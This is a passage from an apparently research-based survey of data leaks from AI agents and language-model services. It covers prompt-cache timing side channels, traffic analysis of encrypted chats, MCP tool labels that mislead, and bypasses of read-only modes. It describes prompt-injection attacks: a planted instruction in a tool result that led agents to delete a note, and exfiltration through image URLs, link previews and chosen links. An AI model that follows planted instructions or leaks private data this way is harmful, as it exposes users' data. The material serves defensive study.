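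Shavit's numbers come from replaying logs, so no agent responded to the audit. The replay treats an attack as over when the audit withholds a call. A live agent might try another way, so the audit may be less safe than it looks. The replay also counts an ordinary task as failed if the audit withholds a call, which may overstate the disruption because a live agent might find a permitted way to finish.

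The attacks were also fixed in advance. An attacker who knew about the exemption would look for a way to leak data through local reads alone, or for a tool that Shavit had put in the wrong group. Shavit acknowledges that either would get past the audit. He sorted the tools by their descriptions, which is reasonable in a benchmark with known tools but riskier with tools from strangers.

Shavit also ran a live pilot with a newer model, GPT-5.2, on ten tasks with two attacks each. The planted text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed it. Because no attack succeeded, Shavit didn't repeat the pilot with the audit switched on. The percentages in the table therefore describe how the audit would work for an agent as easily misled as GPT-4o was in 2024. Twenty runs are also too few to show that the newer model is immune. A model that followed such instructions 14% of the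 time would still have about a 5% chance of following none in 20 runs. The pilot also reused the attack from the old logs, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would respond to an attack designed for it.

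## Measured leaks through timing and caching

Researchers can find unplanned effects in running services, unlike in simulations. They have found some in the response times and encrypted traffic of language-model services.

### How a cache records a read

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it writes the first word of an answer. Many services save the intermediate results and reuse them when a later prompt opens with the same text, which is called prompt caching. As in Ann and Ben's library, the first request fills the cache and later ones get a faster answer. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, tested a small open model on an Nvidia A100 processor and found that with a cached prompt, the answer began after 22% of the usual time. If the reply to a long prompt normally starts after a second, one that starts after about a fifth of a second suggests that someone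 recently sent the same opening.

This affects local reads too. If an agent's model runs on a remote service and the agent opens a file, its next request to the model contains the file's text, which the service may cache. The service's operator receives the text either way, but a shared cache may also let other customers learn about it. They can only test guesses, because a match must be exact and start at the beginning of the prompt.

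Such a customer is a bystander who picks up information nobody meant to send. An agent might also vary its requests on purpose to pass a message to someone watching, as the service in Lampson's confinement problem might. Accidental and deliberate leaks need separate measurements because a bystander gets no help from the sender.

### An audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial services let one customer's prompts speed up another's. Using their own accounts, they timed each service's responses to new random prompts and to prompts whose opening another account had just sent. If the accounts share no cache, both sets of times should have the same distribution. The researchers compared the sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two distributions and gives the probability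 that chance alone would produce one at least that large. With 250 timings per set, they reported caching only if that probability was below one in 100 million, with a further adjustment for repeated tests.

"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports that tests in September and October 2024 detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of the eight shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI was among the seven because it shared the cache for a model that converts text into numbers for search. For their chat models, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within a customer's own organisation, as their documentation said.

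The timing test can miss a cache. DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens read from its cache, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in its response times. They told the affected providers about their findings that October and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

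Detecting a known prompt is much easier than discovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues could not extract other people's prompts token by token, because a single wrong token breaks the match and they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating the measurement is also difficult. Checking for a prompt is a read, but it has the side effect of putting the prompt in the cache, so the next fast answer may be due to the previous check.

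### How resellers bring sharing back

Many customers reach models through a relay, a company or program that forwards their requests to a model provider. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter, a large relay. When two accounts contacted a provider directly, neither could detect the other's prompts. Through OpenRouter, the accounts shared a cache at all three providers, because OpenRouter used its own credentials for everyone and each provider treated them as a single customer.

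The strength of the leak varied by provider. Groq reported cache hits in all the tests between accounts, while OpenAI reported them in 4.8%. Fireworks didn't report cached tokens, but its average response time fell from 428 to 386 milliseconds, a much smaller difference than Addagada measured on dedicated hardware. The sharing stopped when each customer supplied their own provider credentials. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond after he gave its team access.

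Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, studied the problem in five open-source relay programs. By default, none of the programs chose provider credentials based on which customer sent the request. When two test customers shared a credential, one could detect the other's cached prompt through all five programs, with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Of 28 heavily used models on OpenRouter, the researchers found sharing between accounts for 12 and no sharing for one on the route they tested. Results for 11 were inconclusive, and the other four were not tested. They used only one pair of accounts, so these counts don't show how often sharing affects ordinary customers.

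Agent prompts are easier to guess because they usually begin with long instructions and tool descriptions that are the same for every user, and some of these are public. Sun and colleagues collected 17 such openings from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. All of them exceeded 1,024 tokens, a common minimum for caching, before any private text began. An outsider can therefore reproduce the opening, which has to match, and needs to guess only the private text after it.

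In one controlled test, Sun and colleagues recovered an eight-word sequence they had placed in a second account. They knew each word was one of four, so the sequence held 16 bits, and the experiment took 258 requests. They found no stable way to recover arbitrary text from a commercial service. Their measurements also relied on the number of cached tokens that a provider reports with its answer. Unlike response time, this number doesn't vary with network delays.

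### Topics inferred from encrypted conversations

A bystander on the network between a user and a model service doesn't need an account to observe their traffic. Encryption hides the words of an answer but not their lengths. Services usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, so packet sizes reflect word lengths, and the gaps between packets reflect how fast the model writes. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that earlier researchers used such traffic to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topics of 53%.

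In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to recognise a single topic in the traffic of 28 models. They sent 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, and mixed these conversations with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on packet sizes and timing, holding back some versions of the question for testing. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision–recall curve, which reflects how many target conversations it finds and how many of its alarms are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% in this test. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for an Amazon model.

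Few conversations on a real network would be about money laundering, so even a low rate of false alarms could far outnumber the correct ones. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the classifier's performance with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that every alarm would be correct if the classifier needed to find only 5–20% of the money-laundering conversations.

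That projection rests on little data. For four of the 17 models, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half the targets instead of 20%. A single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary conversations, a fifth of the collection, would account for the drop. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations produce 4.3 false alarms, while the one target produces half a correct alarm on average. The 100% figure therefore probably means that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of about that size. One false alarm at the 20% setting would have reduced it to less than 5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The experiment shows clearly that the topic affects the traffic, but not that an observer could pick out one conversation in 10,000 without many false alarms.

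McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or didn't reply. All the results predate the fixes.

### Recognising an agent by its traffic

An agent that researches a question on the web can reveal a great deal about that question even if it only reads pages. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visited 70–140 domains, with a characteristic timing that sporadic human browsing doesn't have. Using only the network addresses and times of the visits, their method recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, according to a similarity measure they designed themselves. Running the agent on the user's own computer doesn't prevent this,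 because the web requests still cross the network.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 runs of tool-using agents to find out how much a company's network administrators could learn without reading anyone's messages. They found that in Claude Code, a web search mostly produces traffic to the model's provider, which carries out the search, while a web fetch makes the user's machine look up the site and download the page. A readOnlyHint would be true for both, but only the fetch puts a direct connection to the site on the user's network.

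Telling activities apart was harder when Li and colleagues hid the network addresses. In 72.7% of runs, the best of 13 existing methods identified which of five types of work an agent was doing. For individual steps, which Li and colleagues sorted into 47 groups, accuracy was only 35.5–46.2%. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate at distinguishing malicious runs from harmless ones, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a method that labelled every run harmless would have scored 90.4%. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

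In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents working on ten types of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A classifier identified the type of task from traffic between the agents and their model about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised. Accuracy fell to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on teams organised one way and tested it on teams organised another.

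These conditions favour the observer. The classifier only had to choose among ten types of task it had already seen, and Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the observer knew where each run began and ended. Every agent also used the same small model on the researchers' own computers. An observer of a real network would face tasks outside the ten and might not know which traffic belonged to which run.

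### How many observations it takes

A timing leak can exist but be too faint to be much use. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) used a live server with real users to measure how other people's requests obscure the difference in response time between cached and uncached prompts. The average difference divided by the normal variation was 0.78 before any extra load was added, and it fell to 0.21 when two programs sent additional requests.

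In a later experiment, Abu Bakar counted how often the cached prompt in a pair was faster, and calculated how often a majority vote over several pairs would be right.

| Share of the test overlapping with added requests | One comparison correct | Majority of nine correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| About 39% | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| About 61% | 52.5% | 56.2% |

The vote assumes that the comparisons are independent. If they are, an observer needs about 15 comparisons in the first row and about 1,100 in the last to be right 95% of the time. Getting these comparisons would be difficult if the target prompt appears only once, because the observer's first check fills the cache.

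Noise isn't a dependable defence, though. When the added requests overlapped with almost the whole test, single comparisons were correct 58.4% of the time, more often than at 61% overlap. Abu Bakar found a similar loss of signal on a second setup with the same server software, but results with different software were inconclusive. Background load also doesn't hide a cached-token count that the provider includes in its reply.

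No agent in these experiments tried to send a message through its timing or a cache. Li and colleagues included malicious tasks, but the agents weren't signalling to the observer. The results therefore measure leaks to bystanders and don't show how large deliberate leaks could be. A bystander can use only the variation that the work happens to produce, while a sender and a receiver can agree beforehand on what a variation means. Lampson pointed out that noise would slow them down but not necessarily stop them.

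### What padding, delay and separate caches cost

McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways to disguise streamed answers. They ran the tests on GPT-4o mini, where these defences worked less well than on most models.

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Classifier's score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth display |
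| Insert dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

For most other models, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. The score remains high with random padding, but McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Better classifiers could make the attack practical despite the padding.

A service can also hide its cache by delaying cached answers. Users then lose the extra speed, but Gu and colleagues note that the provider still saves computing time. A fixed delay was enough for Ann and Ben's library, but real uncached answers vary in speed. *Mirage* (2026) points out that hiding the difference completely means making cached answers as slow as the slowest uncached ones.

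Separate caches prevent the leak no matter how many observations another customer makes. Gu and colleagues expected separation to cost little because different people rarely send prompts with long identical openings, but agents routinely do. *CachePrune* (2026) warns that blocking sharing drastically reduces cache hits and uses more memory. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost by replaying 5,713 requests from a public collection of conversations, each preceded by one of five public agent prompts. Complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything.

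A cheaper design lets customers share the cached public opening but caches everything from the first private token separately for each customer. In the same replay, this cost 1.7–2.5% more than sharing everything, and no customer could reach another's private text in the cache. Addagada estimates that a similar design keeps 93% of the benefit of caching.

This depends on someone labelling the text correctly. Sun and colleagues treat files, tool results and anything else inserted during a run as private unless the operator has approved it as a fixed public template. The provider must also keep private text separate. None of the providers they measured gave relays a guaranteed way to do this for each customer when customers share a credential.

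## Surveys of tool labels and tool code

MCP clients can identify read-only tools from their annotations, but only if developers supply those annotations. Two surveys from September 2026 counted how many tools have any.

### Counting the labels

The official MCP registry is a public list of servers, each of which offers one or more tools. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, copied the whole registry on 27 July and found 18,688 servers. They asked the 9,234 servers that a client can reach over the network for their lists of tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. They didn't call any of the tools, so the census records what developers claim about their tools, not what the tools do.

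Of the tools, 26.0% had no annotations. The most common combination of labels, found on 39.9%, was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent (harmless to repeat) and open-world. A developer would naturally give the clinic fetch the same four labels.

However, a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools, and it fills in all four hints on every one. Without this publisher, the share of tools with no annotation rises to 47.2%, and the share with the most common combination of hints drops from 39.9% to 7.3%. These figures imply that about four in five of the publisher's 44,227 tools carry that combination. The labels may be accurate, since a large collection of look-up tools would have much the same labels. Glama's *Ons Uk*, a directory page for one of the publisher's servers, describes a catalogue of datasets from the UK's Office for National Statistics. But a template applied without thought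 would produce the same data, and Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusion about what the publisher intended.

At least 52.8% of all tools have a readOnlyHint of true, or 26.0% if we exclude that publisher. Only 3.1% are labeled as destructive, and this share hardly changes without the publisher.

All these tools run on remote servers, so every read in the census is an external read unless the user runs the server herself. This is true even if the developer correctly labels the tool closed-world.

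### Why a random sample gave a different figure

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 of the 7,258 active servers that developers distribute through npm, the main repository of JavaScript packages, for people to run on their own computers. He tried to start each server once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Only 195 started. Of the rest, 53 needed credentials, 150 failed to start properly, and two packages were unavailable.

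The 195 servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotation. Every server that offered tools had labelled either all of them (72 servers) or none (122). An earlier run of the same study found four servers that labelled only some of their tools, but developers usually seem to decide about labels once per server. In the larger census, 76.7% of servers with several tools and at least one label varied the labels from tool to tool, so developers who label their tools don't always use a single template.

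Leaving the one large publisher out of the census closes about two-thirds of the gap between 26.0% and 58.8%. The remaining 12 percentage points may reflect a real difference between remote and local servers, since only about 5% of servers in the registry come in both forms.

They could also be due to chance. If a server labels all its tools or none, Afsar's percentage rests on 194 decisions, not 2,766, and some count for much more than others. One server offers 300 tools, 11% of the total. If its developer had made the opposite choice, the result would have moved by 11 points.

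The choice of servers matters at least as much in other counts. Afsar ran the same program on a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular community servers and found that only 41.5% of tools had no annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, leaving 82.5% without. These percentages are not good estimates for MCP tools in general, and they don't reflect how often agents call each tool. But in every count, at least a large minority of tools had no annotations.

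### Descriptions that don't match the code

Besides its annotations, a tool has a description in ordinary language, which the model reads when it chooses what to call. The model can't see the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the two for tools written in Python. By their definition, a tool is inconsistent if

claimed function ≠ actual function, or actual effects ⊈ claimed effects.

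A tool fails the second condition if it has an effect that its description leaves out, but not if its description warns of an effect that never happens. Shi and colleagues divide undeclared side effects into three kinds and illustrate each with an imaginary tool described as "Search local files by name."

| Kind | What the description leaves out | What the imaginary tool also does |
|---|---|---|
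| State change | A lasting change to the system | Changes the permissions of the folder it searches |
| Data leakage | Sensitive data going to an outside party | Uploads the search term |
| Resource use | Heavy use of the processor, disk or network | Indexes the whole disk first |

They also found real cases. One tool is described as converting a local PDF file to formatted text, but its code uploads the file to an outside service. Someone with a confidential contract might choose this tool because the conversion seems to happen on her own machine.

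A second tool sends a document to a text-extraction service called Unstructured and returns the text. It also saves intermediate files to disk, which isn't in its description. Shi and colleagues count the saved files as an undeclared effect, but not the transfer to Unstructured, because the developer disclosed it. Because their method measures disclosure, a tool can send out any amount of private data and still be consistent, provided the transfer is in its description.

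Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to check thousands of tools. It collects a tool's main function and the functions it calls, up to three levels deep, without running any of them. It then gives the code and the tool's description to a language model and asks whether they agree and, separately, whether they conflict. If the two answers contradict each other, the model reviews the reasons for both and decides.

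Shi and colleagues checked 400 real tools by hand, and the program's results on them depended heavily on the wording of the question. The program found only 47% of the inconsistent tools when it asked about agreement. Asking about conflict allowed it to find them all, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. With both questions and the deciding step, it found 97.5% of the inconsistent tools, and 96.0% of its alarms were correct.

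Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, and 17,030 of the tools had a description that they could compare with code. The program classified 1,907 of these as inconsistent, or 11.2%. The most common fault was a description of something the code couldn't do. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8% of the inconsistent tools, which is about 473 tools, or 2.8% of those audited. 183 servers accounted for 60% of inconsistencies of all kinds, so a registry could find most of them by examining relatively few servers.

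The true share of tools with undeclared effects is probably higher than 2.8%, because each tool counts only under its main fault and some have several faults. Shi and colleagues list the PDF converter both as an overclaim, because it doesn't work locally, and as a data leak, so it may not be among the 473.

The program also misses more inconsistencies than the 97.5% suggests. The hand-checked sample had 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it hadn't, but the full set had 15,123 unflagged tools. The program had missed five inconsistencies among the 200 unflagged tools in the sample. At the same rate, it would have missed about 380 in the full set, its real detection rate would be about 83%, and roughly 13% of the audited tools would be inconsistent in some way. These estimates are rough because they rest on only five misses, and Shi and colleagues don't report the errors on real tools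 separately for side effects.

### How often is readOnlyHint false?

The comparison between descriptions and code doesn't measure how many read-only labels are wrong, because Shi and colleagues used each tool's name, description and input format, but not its annotations. A tool can also have a faulty description without a wrong label, or the reverse. If a file search secretly uploads the search term, its description is incomplete, but a readOnlyHint of true may still be correct by the schema, because the tool changes nothing. Conversely, DCIChecker would find nothing wrong with a tool that deletes files if its developer described it accurately but labeled it read-only by mistake.

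The two faults coincide when a supposedly read-only operation writes data. *Don't believe everything you read* (2026), an earlier comparison of descriptions and code, gives the example of a server whose developers document its GitHub integration as read-only, although the code includes an undocumented function that modifies user information.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct measurement in *When Neither Side Confirms*, a study of how people come to approve, or not approve, destructive tool calls. They took 1,000 source-code repositories from the registry and used a program to pick out tools that might delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models then read the code of 366 of these tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The models judged 269 of the 366 to be destructive.

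Yao and colleagues estimate that 5.4% of such tools are labeled safe and have no confirmation step of their own. When the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that their program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. Including these raises the estimate to at least 10.6%.

A "safe" label here means either a readOnlyHint of true or a destructiveHint of false, and Yao and colleagues don't report the two separately. Some of these labels may also be right. Two people rechecked a sample of 60 tools and disagreed with the models five times. Each time, the models had classified an action as destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. However, the estimate leaves out every tool labeled read-only that makes a small change or discloses data.

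Another limitation, for anyone writing an approval rule, is that Yao and colleagues estimated how many destructive tools have a safe label. The rule has to start from the label, so its writer needs to know how likely a tool with a safe label is to be destructive. In the 40 repositories, 319 of the 1,519 tools were destructive. Suppose a tenth of those, 32 tools, have a safe label. If 600 harmless tools also have one, about one in 20 tools with a safe label is destructive. If only 100 harmless tools do, the share is about one in four.

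No published study appears to have tested read-only labels directly, by running a sample of the labelled tools in a sandbox and recording what changed. Researchers would first have to decide what a tool's "environment" includes, which the schema leaves open. For example, a read-only label on the document tool that saves intermediate files would be false if the environment includes the disk of the machine the tool runs on, but arguably true if it includes only the user's own documents.

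A client could instead ignore the developer's labels and have a language model classify each tool from its description. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this on 120 tools that three people had labelled. The model agreed with their consensus on 95.8% of the labels for a tool's main action. Agreement was lower for externality, roughly whether a tool reaches outside parties (86.6%), and for the sensitivity of its data (85.7%). The set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so a model might do better on ordinary ones. Still, the model did worst on the two labels that matter most for external reads. The people and the model also saw only the tools' descriptions, not their code, so neither would have noticed the PDF converter's upload.

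### Who acts on the labels

A false label does harm only if somebody relies on it. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that corresponds directly to readOnlyHint. The Model Context Protocol maintainers reported in March 2026 that about 17% of users had enabled this mode. They knew of no client that let users filter tools by annotation, and considered GitHub's mode the nearest equivalent in production. AI Engineer (2026), in a write-up of a talk by GitHub's Sam Morrow, gives the same figure and adds that most users never changed the server's default settings. Users who left read-only mode off may therefore have done so more from inertia than from deciding to let agents write.

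Approval prompts are also less common than the specification recommends. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used a language model to classify the source code of 1,723 GitHub applications that call MCP tools. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in more than 96% of the cases they checked. Only 37.2% of the applications had a step that holds a call until the user approves it, while 77.2% had a list of permitted tools or servers that the user sets in advance, and 20.0% had neither.

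About a third of these applications are testing tools or infrastructure, where an approval prompt may make less sense than in an assistant. The 37.2% with an approval step includes both applications that ask about every call and applications that exempt reads, so the survey doesn't show how many let only reads run without approval.

Yao and colleagues looked more closely at 41 popular open-source programs (25 applications and 16 kits for building agents) and traced what happens by default when an agent calls an ordinary MCP tool. In 32 of the programs, including all 16 kits, the call runs without approval. Seven programs normally ask the user, but one of these, VS Code, skips the prompt for tools labelled read-only. Another program has a language model decide, and OpenAI's Codex CLI decides from the annotations. So readOnlyHint affects approval in only two of the 41 programs. In the 32 programs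 that run calls without approval, the label's accuracy makes no difference to approval because calls that write data run the same way.

These are defaults, and twelve of the kits let developers add an approval step. Closed-source applications also seem more likely to require approval. When Yao and colleagues paired each application with each destructive tool in their sample, 60.7% of the pairs had no approval step. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5%, about what we would expect if all seven had some check by default. For these seven, however, the researchers relied on documentation instead of code.

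Yao and colleagues also tested agents without an approval step. They built the agents with four of the kits and asked them to list a user's notes and delete one. The tool that listed the notes was read-only, but its result contained a planted instruction to delete a second note. Four inexpensive models carried out that deletion in 479 of 960 runs, while a fifth model never attempted it.

Applications could ask for approval before running any tool that its developer hadn't labelled read-only or non-destructive, which is close to what MCP's own defaults imply. Yao and colleagues estimate that if every application did this, the share of application–tool pairs in which a destructive tool runs unapproved would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But many harmless tools have no labels. Among tools that the researchers' program had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs that trigger a prompt would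 rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The extra prompts would give developers a good reason to add missing labels, including false ones for tools that write.

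## Reported failures of read-only modes

In most of the read-only mode failures that vendors and security researchers have published, a program wrongly classified some calls as harmless, usually based on the text of a command or query, and allowed them. In others, the call only read data, but sending it caused harm. Wrong labels can also cause read-only modes to fail.

### Lists of safe commands

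Coding agents do much of their work by running commands on the user's computer. The tool that runs these commands can list files or erase them, so a single readOnlyHint can't describe it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead examines each command and skips the confirmation prompt for those it recognises as safe.

This check has failed in at least two ways. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* reports that before version 1.0.4, the list of safe commands was so broad that the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) describes a later flaw, fixed in version 1.0.93, in which command-parsing mistakes let some commands past the read-only check and allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code. To exploit either flaw reliably, an attacker had to get their own text into the agent's context, as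 in any prompt injection.

In its severity score for the first flaw, GitHub rated the possible loss of confidentiality as high and of integrity as none, which means that an attacker could leak files but not alter them. Someone who compiled the list by asking only whether each command changes anything might have included the leaking commands, and this would have been correct under the definition of readOnlyHint. Even a perfect list would not have prevented the second flaw, because the program misread the commands it was checking.

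### Database servers that promised only to read

Agents usually query databases in SQL, which can change or delete data as well as read it. A typical MCP server for a database offers one tool that accepts any SQL text. If the server is supposed to be read-only, something has to block statements that do more than read.

Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL databases ran each agent query inside a read-only transaction, during which PostgreSQL refused all writes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the server accepted several statements in one request, and one of them could end the transaction early. Any statements after that ran with all the permissions of the server's database account, which might include permission to delete every table.

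A small repair fixed the flaw by making the server accept one statement per request and then discard its database connection, but the repair was slow to reach users. An independent researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the first release, and Datadog reported it again with a patch the following April. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, released a fix within days. Anthropic corrected the source code on 29 May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but didn't publish a corrected package. In August, people and automated systems were still downloading the flawed package from npm about 21,000 times a week. Downloads don't measure how many databases were exposed, since one project may download a package many times.

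Datadog recommends giving the server a database account with few permissions, but found that callers could still affect one another because the server reused a pool of open connections. A caller could change a setting on a connection, such as the time limit for queries, and the next caller to use that connection would inherit it. With a short enough limit, most of the next caller's queries would fail. The first caller hasn't changed any stored data, but has changed what another caller sees, which Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference forbids. Discarding the connection after each call removes this effect too.

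Other servers inspect the text of a query before passing it to the database. Sawicki describes a flaw in this kind of check in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and MySQL databases and offers agents a tool with "readonly" in its name. Akamai, a security company, found two more such flaws in a review of about 300 official MCP servers, presented in 2026. In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed weaknesses in its own PostgreSQL server (*CVE-2026-85787*; *CVE-2026-87911*).

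| Server | How it recognised an acceptable query | What could still happen | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySQL | The text began like a read and contained no forbidden phrase | A second statement in the same request changed the database | Fixed in version 4.0.9 |
| Apache Doris | The first part of the text passed a check | An attacker ran arbitrary commands on the database | Patched in December 2025 |
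| Apache Pinot | The text began like a read | Anyone who could reach the server queried any table | Optional login added in October 2025; the weak check remained |
| AWS PostgreSQL server | The text contained nothing on a list of forbidden inputs | An attacker changed data or, in some installations, ran commands on the host machine | Fixed in version 1.1.7 |

The Doris server also checked each user's identity, assigned the user a clearance level and attached rules for validating queries. But one of the five arguments to its query function reached the database without any check, and the validator examined only the start of the combined text.

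These checks rarely reject ordinary queries, which makes them convenient for users, but they can miss writes. A list of forbidden phrases allows anything its developers didn't anticipate, and a validator that checks only the beginning of a query allows anything that comes later. Neither can therefore guarantee that the tool only reads. They have the opposite bias to Lucassen's effect system, which raised false alarms but never missed an effect of the kind it tracked.

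In both PostgreSQL bulletins, AWS mainly advises having the database enforce the limit. The server should connect through a dedicated role, PostgreSQL's term for an account with its own permissions. For read-only use, that role should only be able to connect and read the parts of the database the agent needs. It should never be a superuser, since a superuser can also read stored credentials, ignore rules about which rows a user may see, and end other people's sessions. The attack that reached the host machine worked only on customer-managed databases, and only if the role was a superuser or had explicit permission to run programs on the database server.

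AWS still recommends the text check as a second layer. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), a bulletin about a bypass in its MySQL server, calls the server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and the database user's permissions the effective boundary. This ranking seems right, because a text check has to predict what a query will do, whereas the database applies permissions while it runs the query. The read-only transaction in Anthropic's server also took effect inside the database, but the query could switch it off, which it can't do to a role's permissions if the role has no right to change them.

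A database role with read-only permissions can still read too much, and the database doesn't control what the agent does with the rows afterwards. The third server that Akamai singled out, for Alibaba's database service, illustrates the first problem. One of its components has a single tool, which searches descriptions of the database's tables, and anyone who can reach the component can use the tool without logging in. A stranger can therefore learn the names and structure of a company's tables. Stricter enforcement of read-only access wouldn't prevent this, because the tool makes no changes. Alibaba classified the report as "not applicable" and decided not to fix the problem.

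### Images, link previews and page fetches

Displaying an image can leak data even if the model never calls a fetch tool. ChatGPT could include an image in an answer by writing the image's address, and the user's app then loaded the image from that address. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) describes how planted instructions could make the model write private data into the query string of an address on the attacker's server. The app would send the data to that server when it loaded the image. The system trusted the part of the app that displays answers, which handled the address as formatting.

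In December 2023, OpenAI made the app check whether an image is safe before displaying it. Willison called this check half-baked. OpenAI hadn't yet added it to the iPhone app, and he expected an inventive attacker could disguise data well enough to pass it. Blocking all images from outside sites would have been simpler to reason about, but would also have removed harmless ones. In 2026, OpenAI described a newer check on addresses.

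When someone posts a link in Slack or Discord, the chat service fetches the page to show a preview with its title and a picture. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, passed on a warning from the security researcher Johann Rehberger about chatbots in such services. If planted text gets a chatbot to post a link with private data in the address, the chat service sends that data to the linked site when it fetches the preview, even if nobody clicks.

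The chat service makes this fetch, so no label on the chatbot's own tools describes it. Posting a message is a write, so a cautious client might ask the user first, but she would think she was approving only a message to her colleagues. An app that posts to Slack can prevent the fetch by turning off previews for its messages, provided its developer knows about the setting and remembers to use it.

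By 2026, some vendors had designed fetch tools to guard against this kind of leak. Claude's chat assistant keeps a summary of a user's past conversations and can search them, so it has access to private data that could leak. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes as "designed to be read-only". Anthropic also limited the tool to addresses that the user had typed or that came from an approved source, such as the assistant's search tool. Ordinary software enforced this rule, so planted text couldn't override it, and the model couldn't open an address it had composed from the user's private data.

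The approved sources also included pages the tool had already fetched. Willison (2026) recounts in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Paul built a website that offered the assistant a series of links and learned about the user from the ones it followed. He recovered his own name, home city and employer. The site had written every address in advance, so a check for private text in the addresses might have found none. The information was in the choice of link, which counts as information under Shannon's measure regardless of how the links are worded.

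Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from opening links it found in fetched pages. The company told Paul that it had already discovered the problem internally and didn't pay him a reward. The fix also hinders ordinary research, because an agent that finds a useful link in an article can't follow it directly.

Anthropic had not presented the original rule as a guarantee. Its developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source of addresses and warned of "residual risk". Developers worried about leaks could turn the tool off, restrict it to known safe domains, or limit the number of requests. Limiting requests caps the total amount of data that can leak but doesn't prevent leaks.

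### Google Web Accelerator

All these failures involve an attacker or a researcher acting as one. In an older case, a program's reads did serious damage that nobody intended.

In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching links before the user clicked them. Although HTTP classes such fetches as safe, Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that a few customers of 37signals, a Chicago software company, soon complained of deleted accounts. The company traced the deletions to the accelerator, which had been following links that performed actions such as deleting an account. 37signals blocked the program within 30 minutes of finding the cause.

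Many sites put a confirmation box in front of such links. Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that this didn't help, because the box was a script that ran when a person clicked, and the accelerator requested the address without clicking. An agent that calls a service directly can bypass a confirmation box in the same way, so the approval step has to be somewhere that every request passes through.

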